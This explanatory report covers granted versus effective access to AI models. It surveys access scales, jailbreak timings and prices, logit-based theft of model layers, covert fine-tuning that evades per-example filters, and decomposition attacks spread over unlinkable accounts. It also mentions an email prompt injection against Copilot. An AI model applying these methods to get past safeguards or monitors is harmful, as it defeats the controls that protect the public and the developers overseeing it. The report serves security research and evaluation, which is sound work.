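# Granted and Effective Access to AI Models: How Far Attackers Get, and How to Measure It

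## Access levels and what attackers can reach beyond them

Access to an AI model is the ability to use it, inspect it or change it. The companies behind the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, offer the public a chat window and software makers a programming interface, and sometimes let customers train a model further on their own data. They keep the model itself on their servers. Other developers, such as Meta and Mistral AI, have put whole models online for anyone to download. A model that finds flaws in software or helps with laboratory work is useful to criminals and hostile states as well as to paying customers, so developers who decide who gets access also decide who gets dangerous capabilities. But attackers can go beyond the access they are granted. Some persuade models to ignore their restrictions or train the restrictions away. Others open accounts under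 false names, copy a model's abilities into another model, or try to steal the model.

### Models and the ways to reach them

A language model uses billions of numbers, called weights, to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Training adjusts the weights using a huge number of examples. Anyone who has a copy of the weights and the necessary hardware can run and alter the model without the developer.

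Most people use AI models without access to the weights. They type into a chat window, or their software sends requests through an API (application programming interface) to a model on the developer's servers. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) treats these as different kinds of access because a program can send requests through an API automatically and in bulk. Some APIs also return information beyond the answer, such as the probability the model gave to each candidate for the next word.

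Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. It takes far less knowledge, money and computing power than training a model from scratch, according to a report on openly released models by the NTIA, the US government's telecommunications policy agency. This helps both companies that want a model to handle a neglected language and attackers who want to remove its restrictions. In a fine-tuning service, the customer supplies the examples, and the developer trains and hosts the altered model without handing over the weights.

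Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Developers often distill their own models to get versions that are cheap to run. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, distilled its reasoning model R1 into versions small enough to run on a personal computer. Distillation becomes a security matter when the stronger model belongs to someone else.

Safeguards are measures meant to prevent misuse. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and they also filter inputs and outputs, monitor traffic and check accounts. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse. If they flag a request as related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, a less capable model answers instead. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should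 prevent. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests, so the attacker doesn't need a new one for each request.

Jailbreaking does not change a model's weights, and its effect ends with the session. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) contrasts this with altering the model itself, where the change persists. An attacker who has fine-tuned a model to remove its refusals does not need to jailbreak it in each new session.

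### The access scale

*How Does Access Impact Risk?* (Brammer, 2023), published by the Institute for Security and Technology, replaces the long-standing distinction between "open" and "closed" models with seven levels of access. At level 0, nobody outside the developer can reach the model, and at level 1 the developer publishes a technical paper about it. Level 2 is an API that returns only outputs. Level 3 adds information about components or training, mainly for researchers. At level 4 people can download the model after applying, at level 5 they can download it without applying, and at level 6 the download includes every component. Google DeepMind's Gopher was at level 0, Meta's OPT-175B at level 4, and the multilingual research model BLOOM at level 6.

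The important change comes between levels 3 and 4, where the developer loses most of its power to log what users do, limit how many requests they send and cut them off. Brammer notes that a developer at level 4 may know who downloaded the model and may revoke their privileges, but this does not delete the copies they already have. According to the NTIA, taking the weights off a public website does not stop them from spreading either, since people who already have them can pass them on by other means. Mistral AI, for example, released Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls.

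The current version of such a scale comes from work on outside evaluators, the organisations that test a model for dangerous capabilities with the developer's cooperation. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for them and leaves the word undefined. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, fill the gap with three levels:

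- AL1, or black-box access: the evaluator sends inputs and reads outputs, including the reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that a model produces before its answer.
- AL2, or grey-box access: the evaluator can also fine-tune the model on any data, see the probabilities behind its outputs and see how the safety filters respond.
- AL3, or white-box access: the evaluator can also read and change the model's internal calculations and examine the filters directly.

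Time and background information also matter. Charnock and colleagues set a minimum of 20 business days for evaluators, whereas those who tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release had about a week. As of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried AL3 on a closed model. AL3 does not require handing over the weights, because an evaluator can work through a special API or on the developer's premises. Hurel and colleagues use the same three labels but include access to the weights in AL3, so the label alone does not show whether an evaluator could take a copy of them.

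Access to fine-tuning has widened since 2023. Brammer described controls that keep users from fine-tuning hosted models, and treated fine-tuning as something that comes with downloading a model. Developers have since sold fine-tuning of hosted models as a service; Charnock and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Fine-tuning therefore needs its own step on the access scale.

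| Access level | What the user can do | What the developer can still see | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access | Read published papers about the model | Nothing | There is nothing to withdraw, and a published paper stays public |
| Chat | Type requests and read answers | Requests, answers and account details, for as long as it keeps them | Yes |
| API | Send automated requests in bulk; sometimes see probabilities or adjust how the model picks words | The same, plus the volume and pattern of requests | Yes |
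| Fine-tuning service | Change the model's behaviour with chosen examples, then use the result | The training examples and later requests | Yes, since the altered model stays on its servers |
| Inspection on the developer's systems | Read or change internal calculations under supervision | Whatever the session logs record | Yes, though the user keeps what they learned |
| Possession of the weights | Run, alter and copy the model | At most, who downloaded it | No |

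What a developer sees in the middle rows depends on contracts as well as technology. Some business customers want terms under which the developer stores none of their data. With Fable 5, Anthropic announced that it would keep all traffic for 30 days, in part to catch attacks spread over many requests. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* reports that customers objected. Anthropic responded in September 2026 with new safeguards for businesses. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports the company's claim that these can protect privacy as well as storing no data would, while still letting it police misuse. Those customers had the same access level throughout these changes.

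The scale also leaves out how strong the safeguards are at each level. An evaluator at AL1 has only black-box access, like any API customer, but may be using a "helpful-only" version of the model, which was never trained to refuse harmful requests. That version could be more useful to an attacker than access to the internal calculations of a model with strong safeguards.

### Granted and effective access

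Granted access is what a developer intends a given person or group to be able to do with a model. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson's *Position Paper* (2024) on model access uses a related term, "access style", for a developer's provision of some part of a model under particular permissions or restrictions. Grants can be fine-grained, so people at the same access level can hold different ones. For example, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. The public gets Fable 5, with every safeguard on, while a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers gets Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Anthropic planned a further version for selected biologists, with the biology and chemistry safeguards lifted and the cybersecurity ones left in place. OpenAI also reserves unrestricted use of its cyber-capable models for vetted researchers and partners,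 according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

Effective access is what a particular attacker can do with the model or its capabilities, given their money, time and skill. A developer can list the access it has granted but has to measure effective access, which is defined only for a specified attacker. The same safeguards may stop a curious amateur completely and delay a well-funded team by a few weeks.

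Effective access can also fall short of granted access. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes models that are available from models that people can use, and estimates the hardware needed to run two large models with public weights. The 405-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 needs at least eight Nvidia H100 processors even when compressed. At about $25,000 each, that comes to $200,000 before the cost of servers, and to about $300,000 at the original precision. The figure for the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 is $256,000. These are early-2025 purchase prices, and renting the hardware is often easier. Still, a person can lawfully download weights for free and be unable to do much with them. Smaller and distilled models greatly lower that barrier.

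### Three gaps between the grant and the reality

Effective access can exceed granted access in three ways, and they call for different defences.

Excess use occurs when a legitimate user gets more out of a model than the developer allows. Examples include jailbreaks and the use of an authorized fine-tuning service to remove a model's refusals. Because the attacker has an account, the developer can monitor it and close it.

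Unauthorised entry is when someone who should have no access gets in. They may use stolen passwords, false identities or proxy resellers (businesses that resell access through accounts they control, hiding who the user is), or they may steal the weights. Access can also spread without a break-in. In February 2023 Meta began granting researchers access to its LLaMA model case by case. About a week after it started taking requests, the weights were circulating online, which gave effective access to anyone who could download and run them.

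The third gap is copied capability, where someone acquires the ability in another model, mainly through distillation, without holding the original. Hurel and colleagues also list "capability reconstruction", in which an adversary learns enough about a developer's training methods and data to build something similar. Closing accounts may slow the copying, but it doesn't affect copies that already exist.

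An older definition by Toby Shevlane, which Bucknall and Trager quote, comes close to this division. He described "structured access" as a controlled interaction that should keep users from harmful use and from getting round the restrictions "by modifying or reproducing the system". This covers excess use and copied capability, but it covers unauthorised entry less fully because it assumes the developer has let the user in.

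Hurel and colleagues classify attacks differently, counting both distillation and the theft of weights as model theft. This grouping makes sense for a company guarding its investment, but it is too coarse for judging what an attacker has gained. Someone who steals the weights has the original model with all its capabilities and can alter it at will, whereas a distilled model is an imitation whose quality has to be measured.

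Attackers can also combine these gaps. Someone who stole the credentials of a vetted Mythos 5 user would need no jailbreak to reach the model's cybersecurity abilities, because Anthropic has already lifted the safeguards on them for that user. The thief could then use the account to collect outputs for training another model.

### Thinking like an attacker

Security engineers handle such combinations with threat modelling. They list the assets worth protecting, the people who might want them, the routes those people could take and the resources each route would require. For an AI model, the assets include the weights, the training methods, the dangerous capabilities and the details of the safeguards. Potential attackers include lone criminals, competitors, insiders and state agencies.

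Hurel and colleagues examined part of this problem for outside evaluators of closed models, drawing on three workshops at the end of 2025 and 39 experts in all, with support from Google. Their matrix rates each pairing of access type and risk type as high, medium or low. The ability to change a model's internals is the riskiest type of access, with high ratings for manipulating the model, bypassing its safeguards and putting it to harmful use. Plain querying is among the least risky types overall, but it rates high for jailbreaks and medium for theft, because of distillation. The ratings are expert judgements that the paper calls indicative, and some of the threats behind them are hypothetical. They also include little information about price.

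The time and money an attack takes deserve more attention than that, because few safeguards stop everyone. Anthropic concedes that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, and aims to make the remaining ones slow and expensive enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale. Such a defence can succeed against one attacker and fail against another, so anyone writing a threat model has to specify which attackers it covers. Security levels for model weights, for example, are defined by the kind of attacker they should stop, and companies' risk policies contain similar assumptions.

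An old rule of security is to judge a system by what an attacker can do with it, whatever its designer intended. The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs stated a version of it in 1883, when he demanded that a military cipher remain safe even after the enemy had captured the equipment. Hurel and colleagues describe a case from early 2025 that shows why the rule matters for AI. Researchers at Aim Security Labs found that an email from outside a company could carry hidden instructions to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works with the company's messages and files, and cause it to leak private data. The sender of such an email has no account or permission, so a list of granted access would have shown that person as having no access.

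An attacker who gets help from a model may gain nothing by it, because the same help may be available from a search engine or a model that is free to download. The NTIA assesses open weights by their marginal risk, which is the risk they add beyond what such alternatives already pose. This test is just as useful for jailbreaks and stolen accounts.

### What kinds of evidence there are

Effective access is hard to observe, partly because successful attackers have no reason to publish and developers disclose few incidents. Five kinds of evidence are relevant to it.

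- Mathematical proofs answer the question of what is possible or impossible for any attacker or any filter of a stated type. The answer is certain as long as the assumptions hold, and real systems may not satisfy them.
- Controlled tests show how far particular testers got against a particular system with a known amount of time and money. When they fail, a better-funded team might still succeed.
- Reports from live services answer a different question: what attackers have actually tried. They contain only what the developer noticed and chose to publish.
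- Case reports reconstruct how one incident unfolded. A single case is enough to prove that something can happen, though it gives no idea how often.
- Expert assessments address what a capable attacker could probably do where no public test or incident exists, as with the theft of a leading model's weights by a state. Their worth depends on who the experts are and on how much they were able to see.

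## What can be proved about model outputs and safety filters

Few mathematical proofs apply to commercial language models. The best known is about the scores a model computes before it picks each word. Another line of argument is about the filters that guard fine-tuning services.

### Copying accuracy and copying behaviour

Researchers who study model theft distinguish between accuracy, which means doing as well as the original model on some kind of task, and fidelity, which means giving the same output as the original for every input, including the original's mistakes. Distillation usually aims for accuracy. Fidelity is much harder, and older methods achieved it only on small, simple networks. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) achieved it for the final layer of several commercial language models.

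### Why outputs give away a model's width

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before choosing the next token, it condenses the text so far into a list of *h* numbers, *g*. The length of this list, *h*, is the model's width, which tends to rise with its total size. The final layer multiplies *g* by a table of weights, *W*, which has *h* columns and one row for each token in the vocabulary. The product, *W·g*, is a list of scores, one per token, which a standard formula turns into probabilities.

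A language model's vocabulary is usually much larger than its width. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, while the widths of Meta's first LLaMA models range from 4,096 to 8,192. Such a model computes a score for every token from only a few thousand numbers, so the scores can't all vary independently.

For example, suppose a toy model has four tokens and *h* = 2, and the rows of *W* are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1). If *g* is (2, 1), the scores are (2, 1, 3, 1). If *g* is (1, 3), they are (1, 3, 4, −2). If *g* is the sum of those two vectors, (3, 4), the scores are (3, 4, 7, −1), which is the sum of the other two lists of scores.

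This happens with any *W*. Any three pairs of numbers are linearly dependent, meaning that some combination of them, with multipliers not all zero, adds up to zero. Multiplying by *W* preserves that combination, so the three lists of scores are linearly dependent too. However many lists an observer collects, at most two will be linearly independent. An observer who had never seen *W* could count the independent lists and infer that the width is at least 2.

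In general, *n* lists of scores placed side by side form a table *Q* = *W·H*, where the columns of *H* are the *n* values of *g*. Because *W* has *h* columns, the rank of *Q* (the number of independent lists in it) is at most *h*. It equals *h* if *W* and *H* both have rank *h*. This requires that no column of *W* be redundant and that the prompts be varied enough for the values of *g* to span all *h* dimensions.

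The upper limit holds for any model with such a final layer, but the equality can fail. GPT-2 Small has a width of 768, but Carlini and colleagues measured 757. They traced the difference to the model, which in practice uses only 757 of its dimensions. On five other open models, their measurement was exact or off by one.

The same outputs also determine *W* itself, but only up to a mixing of its columns. For example, doubling every number in *W* and halving every number in *g* doesn't change the scores.

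### What the commercial models gave away

OpenAI gave the researchers permission to try the method on five of its models. For under $20 in API fees, they extracted the entire final layer of two, ada and babbage, and found widths of 1,024 and 2,048, which OpenAI confirmed. They also measured the width of GPT-3.5-turbo, a model behind ChatGPT, but OpenAI asked them not to publish it. They estimated that extracting the final layer would cost under $2,000 for one version of GPT-3.5-turbo and about $8,000 for another, but they did not do so.

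The attack did not recover the rest of each model. The rank argument works because the last step is a plain multiplication. The earlier layers also contain nonlinear steps, which do not preserve linear dependence, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way past them. They also saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer, which reveals something about the model's size but is not enough to run the model.

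A companion post, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), dates the discovery to 2020. The researchers saw no interesting use for it until October 2023, when they realised it would work on commercial APIs. They warned the affected companies that December. By early March 2024, Google and OpenAI had restricted requests that adjusted the scores of chosen tokens and also returned probabilities, which made the attack considerably more expensive but not impossible. Anthropic had never let users adjust scores, so its models were not vulnerable.

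### Later work on leakage

How much an API still reveals depends on the provider and the date. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) describes OpenAI as the only major commercial provider that still gave access to probabilities, and only for a handful of models. *What do your logits know?* (2026) lists Google's Gemini and several OpenAI models among those whose APIs return scores for the 20 likeliest tokens. It reports that these scores are enough to recover details of the input that a user might expect to stay hidden.

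Complete probabilities reveal more than the model's width. Most models scale *g* to a fixed length before the final multiplication. In the toy model, this would put every *g* on a circle, which *W* would stretch into an ellipse. Finlayson and colleagues show that the outputs of real models lie on a many-dimensional version of such an ellipse, different for each model. Knowing this ellipse would reveal more of the final layer, but the cost of collecting enough outputs to find it grows faster than the cube of the width. At September 2025 prices, they estimate a cost of about $1,000 for OpenAI's small babbage-002, over $150,000 for GPT-3.5-turbo and over $16 million for a model with 70 billion parameters (individual weights). Fitting an ellipse to the 70-billion-parameter model's outputs would then take thousands of years with known methods, though they do not rule out the discovery of a faster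 one.

An API that shows only the order of the tokens, not their probabilities, can still leak the model's final layer. In *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) prove that complete rankings determine this layer, again up to a mixing of columns, as the number of rankings grows without limit. The proof assumes that *g* follows a bell-shaped distribution and that all tokens' scores vary equally. Real models fit the bell shape only roughly, and the researchers recovered an approximation of the layer in a test on a small open model.

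The paper proves that exact reconstruction, which means finding a *W* that can produce a given set of rankings, is NP-hard, so no fast general method is known. This result covers the worst case, and typical cases might be easier. A simple defence is for an API to show only the top of each ranking, and the paper suggests listing no more tokens than the model's width. A list of that length hides the layer but still lets a developer check whether weights that turn up online are its own.

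*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates a model's architecture using only the probability of the token the model chose and the time it took to respond. Across 32 open models, the width estimates were off by 23% on average and exactly right for four. For models above three billion parameters, estimates of total size and number of layers were off by about 53%, even when the researchers supplied the correct width. The method needed 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the one from 2024, typically about 400 billion per model. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, that is $400,000 for a rough estimate of the architecture. A state agency could afford that but seems to have little reason to spend it.

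Text alone gives a cruder estimate for much less effort. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) asked each model up to 1,400 factual questions of increasing obscurity. Obscure facts can't be worked out from other facts, so a model has to store them, and a larger model has room for more. After calibration on 93 open models, a model's score on the questions predicts its size to within a factor of about three. Restricting access to the model's output scores doesn't prevent this, although a model that refuses many questions will look smaller than it is.

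Proofs of safety can also fail because computers round numbers. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so in theory outputs can't reveal the overall level of the scores. But computers round large numbers more coarsely, and Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, found that this reveals the level on interfaces that let users adjust scores, even if they return only the chosen token. They confirmed the leak on 11 public models and used it to extract the final layer of a small one, up to a linear transformation. Subtracting the highest score from every score before applying the user's adjustment removed the leak in their tests.

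The rank argument also extends from single tokens to longer passages. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) built tables with prompts as rows and possible continuations as columns, and found that a table of low rank closely approximates them. A model's response to one prompt is therefore roughly a weighted sum of its responses to others. They generated coherent continuations of a prompt while sending the model only unrelated prompts, some of them nonsense. Because the prompt being continued is never sent, they note that this method might defeat filters on incoming prompts. They demonstrated it on an open model with about a billion parameters.

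A few weeks later, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) proved in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* that an algorithm with access to next-token scores can learn a close imitation of an entire model, provided that the model's tables are near enough to low rank. The number of queries grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, which theorists count as efficient. But the theorem requires the approximation error to shrink as a high power of the rank, and in the open model they measured, it shrank as roughly the 0.1 power. At that rate, halving the error takes about a thousand times the rank. A simplified version of the algorithm, applied to a model with 8 million parameters, produced readable but clumsy sentences. For larger models, the evidence on copying has to come from experiments.

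### Filters that judge one item at a time

Companies that offer fine-tuning commonly screen the customer's training examples and, later, the altered model's answers. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, argue that such screening cannot prevent misuse if it judges each example or answer alone, however good its judgement is. They make two assumptions:

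- Some requests that contain harmful text are legitimate, such as a request to translate or classify it.
- The model has several harmless ways of answering the same request.

Developers would find it hard to give up either varied wording or the translation and classification of harmful text. Models normally vary their wording, and OpenAI's published rules allow its models to translate and classify harmful text, which moderators and researchers need.

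If an attacker uses only examples and requests that an honest customer might also send, a filter that checks them one at a time must either let them all through or turn away honest customers too. Yet the model's choice between harmless answers can carry information to someone who knows what each choice means, and an attacker can use fine-tuning to set up such a code. Checking each item more carefully doesn't help, because the items contain nothing that breaks the rules.

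This is an argument by construction and less formal than the rank lemma, so it matters whether the construction works. Davies and colleagues tested it on OpenAI's fine-tuning service with multiple-choice questions about explosive devices and copyright violation, all of which broke the company's rules. Their training data passed OpenAI's screening. The fine-tuned GPT-4o then correctly answered 98.4% of new questions about explosives and all of those about copyright. The researchers added stricter filters, which checked each exchange for rule-breaking and for anything suspicious. With these filters, one version of the attack still scored 96.7% on explosives and 100% on copyright, and another scored 82.0% and 87.2%. The same filters cut the scores of two older attacks, which relied on coded text, to between 16% and 34%.

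The attack also worked, though somewhat less reliably, when the training data contained no harmful text, so stricter rules for training data would not be enough to prevent it.

The demonstration was limited to multiple-choice answers, and choosing one of four options conveys only two bits of information, far less than a page of instructions. The researchers sketch an extension to free text but did not test it. They also selected questions on which several models already agreed, so the test concerns whether a model's existing knowledge can get past the filters, not whether that knowledge would help anyone build a weapon. They do not regard their method as the most practical way to attack a fine-tuning service.

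### Checks across many requests and accounts

If an attack shows only as a pattern across many items, the defender has to look at them together. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave an AI agent the complete training data and let it question the model before and after fine-tuning. On eight attacks that basic moderation of the training data misses, the agent's detection rate was 56.2% at a setting where it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless fine-tuning jobs. The rate was 23.1% for an agent that could only view training examples.

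These figures are a first estimate. The 1% is a single false alarm in 100 audits of five models from the harmless jobs, and the eight attacks tested did not include the one by Davies and colleagues. Even if the rates held up on a live service, most flagged jobs would be harmless because attacks are rare. Among 10,000 fine-tuning jobs that included ten attacks, such an agent would flag about six of the attackers and 100 honest customers, and someone would have to tell them apart.

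Attackers can also make a pattern less noticeable by using more variations or mixing in ordinary data. When Davies and colleagues used nine variations instead of one, GPT-4o mini still learned the pattern almost as well. They class their attack among "diffuse threats", in which individually harmless steps add up to an unacceptable result. Looking for such threats takes a lot of resources and tends to raise false alarms.

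Ordinary use of a chat window or API has the same weakness, since a user can split a forbidden task into innocent questions. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) tests this with an attacker who has a weak model without safeguards and a strong model with them. Detectors that read one prompt at a time missed the strategy. Defences that track a user's earlier requests showed promise.

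Such records help less when the requests come from several accounts. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) analyses a group that spreads its questions over accounts the service cannot connect and combines the answers elsewhere. If the service keeps a separate record for each account, every member may look harmless. If it keeps one record for everybody, it can lump together strangers who happen to ask about related things. These limits apply even to a defender who understands every request perfectly, because the group combines the answers out of the defender's sight. Similar requests are not enough to show that two accounts belong together, so the defender needs other evidence, perhaps shared payment details, or a way to make new accounts expensive.

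Pooling requests also puts honest users' privacy at risk. Carlini and colleagues, who considered it as a defence against the theft of model layers, warned that the privacy risks were significant. It requires storing the kind of traffic that some of Anthropic's business customers did not want the company to keep. It also misses any part of a task that the attacker does with another company's model or one running on their own computer.

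### From possibility to use

The rank lemma doesn't show how much an attack costs or how often attacks happen. The $20 figure came from an experiment on two small models, and Google and OpenAI raised the cost of the attack by changing their APIs, which left the mathematics unchanged. The researchers who discovered the weakness knew of it for about three years before they found a use for it, and then used it with OpenAI's permission and deleted the data. Another research group found the same weakness at about the same time, and Carlini and colleagues thought that malicious actors were likely to find it too. Finding out whether any did, how often and at what cost would require the companies' own records. Even those records may not help much with the kind of attack that Davies and colleagues describe, because a filter doesn't flag a request if it detects nothing wrong with it.

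## Timed and priced tests of jailbreaks

Researchers who can't see a company's records can still learn what an attack costs by trying it themselves and keeping track of the time and money they spend. For jailbreaks, the bare question of whether an attack is possible has stopped being informative. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the institute's testers had found a universal jailbreak in every system they had tried. But some of these took minutes to find and others took most of a working day, and a jailbreak that works on one forbidden request is worth much less than one that works on hundreds. Testers therefore measure some or all of the following:

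- expert time: how long a specialist needs to find a working jailbreak
- money: usually the API fees an attacker pays during the search
- success rate: the share of attempts that work
- breadth: the share of forbidden requests on which one jailbreak works
- answer quality: how the answers compare with those of the same model without safeguards

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's tests, Xander Davies notes that social media posts make jailbreaking look very easy, while some company papers make it look hard. A post may show that a model said something offensive once, whereas Davies's team looks for a reusable method that gets accurate, harmful information throughout a process that takes many exchanges with the model.

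### Expert hours

The institute's best-known comparison is between two leading models released six months apart. For each, an expert looked for a universal jailbreak for requests about biological misuse. On the older model, this took 10 minutes because a publicly known attack still worked, and that attack succeeded on 98% of the requests. On the newer model, it took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new, more complex attack, which succeeded on 89%. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer to develop an attack like the second one.

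The factor of 40 depends heavily on those 10 minutes. If the older model's developer had fixed that published weakness before the test, the expert would have needed a new attack for that model too, and the gap might have been much smaller. Two models, which the institute does not name, are also too few to give a rate of improvement. Davies himself calls time a "pretty rough metric". An hour by someone who has already broken a dozen models isn't the same as an hour by someone who has broken none.

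Other comparisons show how uneven the safeguards are. For biological misuse, the team needed about 30 minutes to break one developer's recent model and about five hours to break another's. On a single model, breaking the safeguards took five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for a different kind of misuse. Breaking a model with downloadable weights took 20 minutes, compared with five hours for a well-defended hosted model. Someone who has the weights can also cheaply remove the model's refusals rather than jailbreak it.

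The AI Security Institute attributes most of this variation to how much work each company has put into its defences and which topics it built them for. Topics with few harmless uses are easier to defend, because blocking them annoys fewer customers. Defences are incomplete even within a topic, and the testers found that some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

The institute found only a weak link between a model's capability and its robustness to jailbreaks, although some researchers had hoped that smarter models would recognise a harmful request however an attacker disguised it. The institute compared each model's score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, with its robustness to attacks from a public competition that it ran with the security company Gray Swan. Differences in GPQA score accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097).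 Davies describes a slight upward trend, far too weak to explain a 40-fold change. A more capable model can even be easier to attack if it understands a disguised request that a weaker filter misses.

### A price per jailbreak

The institute does not name the models it tests, so its timings are of little use to someone choosing between products. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) names the models and gives prices for jailbreaking them. The team works at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, and ran the same test on four companies' flagship models in July 2026.

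The researchers assembled 1,500 candidate jailbreaks from 67 publicly known or adapted building blocks. A computer made 1,000 of them by combining blocks at random, and one experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to test them) put together the other 500. The targets were 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technical requests that two outside experts had each reviewed. An AI model wrote or selected the other half, which plainly stated their harmful purpose.

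Testing every candidate jailbreak on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers first tried each one on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least half of them, they tried it on 24 others, and if it again worked on at least half, they tried it on all 72. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in a domain. AI graders judged whether each answer complied with the request, stayed on the subject and contained the expected harmful details, but did not check whether those details were correct.

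The random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5, at an average cost of about $58 each, and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the red-teamer's 500 candidates, 385 were universal for Grok and 231 for Gemini, but none broke the other two models. On Grok, skill raised the attacker's success rate about twelvefold, from 6% for random combinations of the same building blocks to 77%.

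Grok 4.5 sometimes gave usable answers without a jailbreak. When the researchers sent each of the 180 technical requests ten times without disguise, Grok 4.5 gave a usable answer at least once for 15 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini each did so for one request, and Fable 5 did so for none.

The dollar figures are estimated API fees for an attacker who draws candidates at random, screens each one on a few requests, confirms the promising ones on about a hundred and stops at the first success. They exclude wages and the cost of building the tools, and Timm and colleagues say that for attackers without those tools, the figures are useful only for comparing models. The estimates also depend heavily on the attacker's method. For cyber requests to Gemini, skipping the screening raises the estimate from $581 to about $6,200. The order of the models stayed the same under every setting the researchers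 tried.

| Domain | Grok 4.5: cost of a universal jailbreak | Grok 4.5: technical requests blocked before the model answered | Gemini 3.1 Pro: cost of a universal jailbreak | Gemini 3.1 Pro: technical requests blocked before the model answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | 39% | $307 | 3% |
| Biological | None found | 81% | None found | 97% |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | 3% | $393 | 0% |
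| Explosives | $164 | 0% | $316 | 0% |
| Cyber | $206 | 0% | $581 | 0% |

The percentages are for requests without a jailbreak. The overall averages of $58 and $278 are lower than any figure in the table because they count a jailbreak that works in any one of the five domains.

Where the search found nothing, the researchers give a lower limit of $14,200 on what an attacker should expect to spend. They base it on a statistical rule of thumb that if none of 1,000 random draws succeeds, one can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about three in 1,000. The limit applies to someone who searches the same pool in the same way. An attacker with a better method might pay much less, and if the pool contains no universal jailbreak, an attacker could search it indefinitely without success.

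"None found" is weaker evidence in biology than in the other domains. When people checked 600 of the graders' verdicts, they found few false alarms, but in biology the graders had missed a third of the successful jailbreaks. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on every biological request would score only about 67%, below the 75% threshold. Ten of the red-teamer's candidates still cleared the threshold and counted as universal in biology for the older Grok 4.3. Grok 4.5 and Gemini also blocked most biological requests before the model wrote anything, which fits the institute's finding that developers defend biology best.

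### The weakest model and a minimum standard

An attacker can choose whichever model is easiest to jailbreak. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), is subtitled "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model". On this view, the effective access of someone with $100 to spend depends on Grok's safeguards, however good Anthropic's are. That holds only if the weakly defended model is capable enough for the attacker's purpose, which the leaderboard does not measure. If the best-defended models are also much more capable, their safeguards still keep that extra capability from the attacker, at least until the less defended models catch up.

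Timm and colleagues propose a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, under which none of the listed jailbreaks, or variants that an attacker could readily discover, should reliably get usable help in the five domains. They deliberately set the bar low enough for developers to meet with publicly known defences that competitors already use, so a model that fails is behind the state of the art. A model that passes may still be insecure, because the standard excludes attacks that adapt to the target's responses, which are often stronger but cost more to run. A developer could also prepare only for the listed techniques, a problem with any published test, and FAR.AI plans to revise the list as attacks change.

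### Success rates on newer models

The four models on the leaderboard already have successors. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers models up to November 2026 and reports the chance that a single attempt gets past the safeguards. For requests about biological weapons, the chance was 2.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 3.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For chemical weapons, it was 1.4%, 2.3% and 5.7%. The safeguards on all three were slightly easier to get past for biology than for chemistry, the reverse of what FAR.AI found for Grok and Gemini. The two projects use different requests, attacks and definitions of success, any of which could explain the difference.

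If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 2.9% chance per attempt would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 24 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse similar versions. That makes persistence less effective, but a skilled attacker learns from each refusal. One success also achieves much less than a universal jailbreak, so these rates can't be converted into FAR.AI's prices or the institute's hours.

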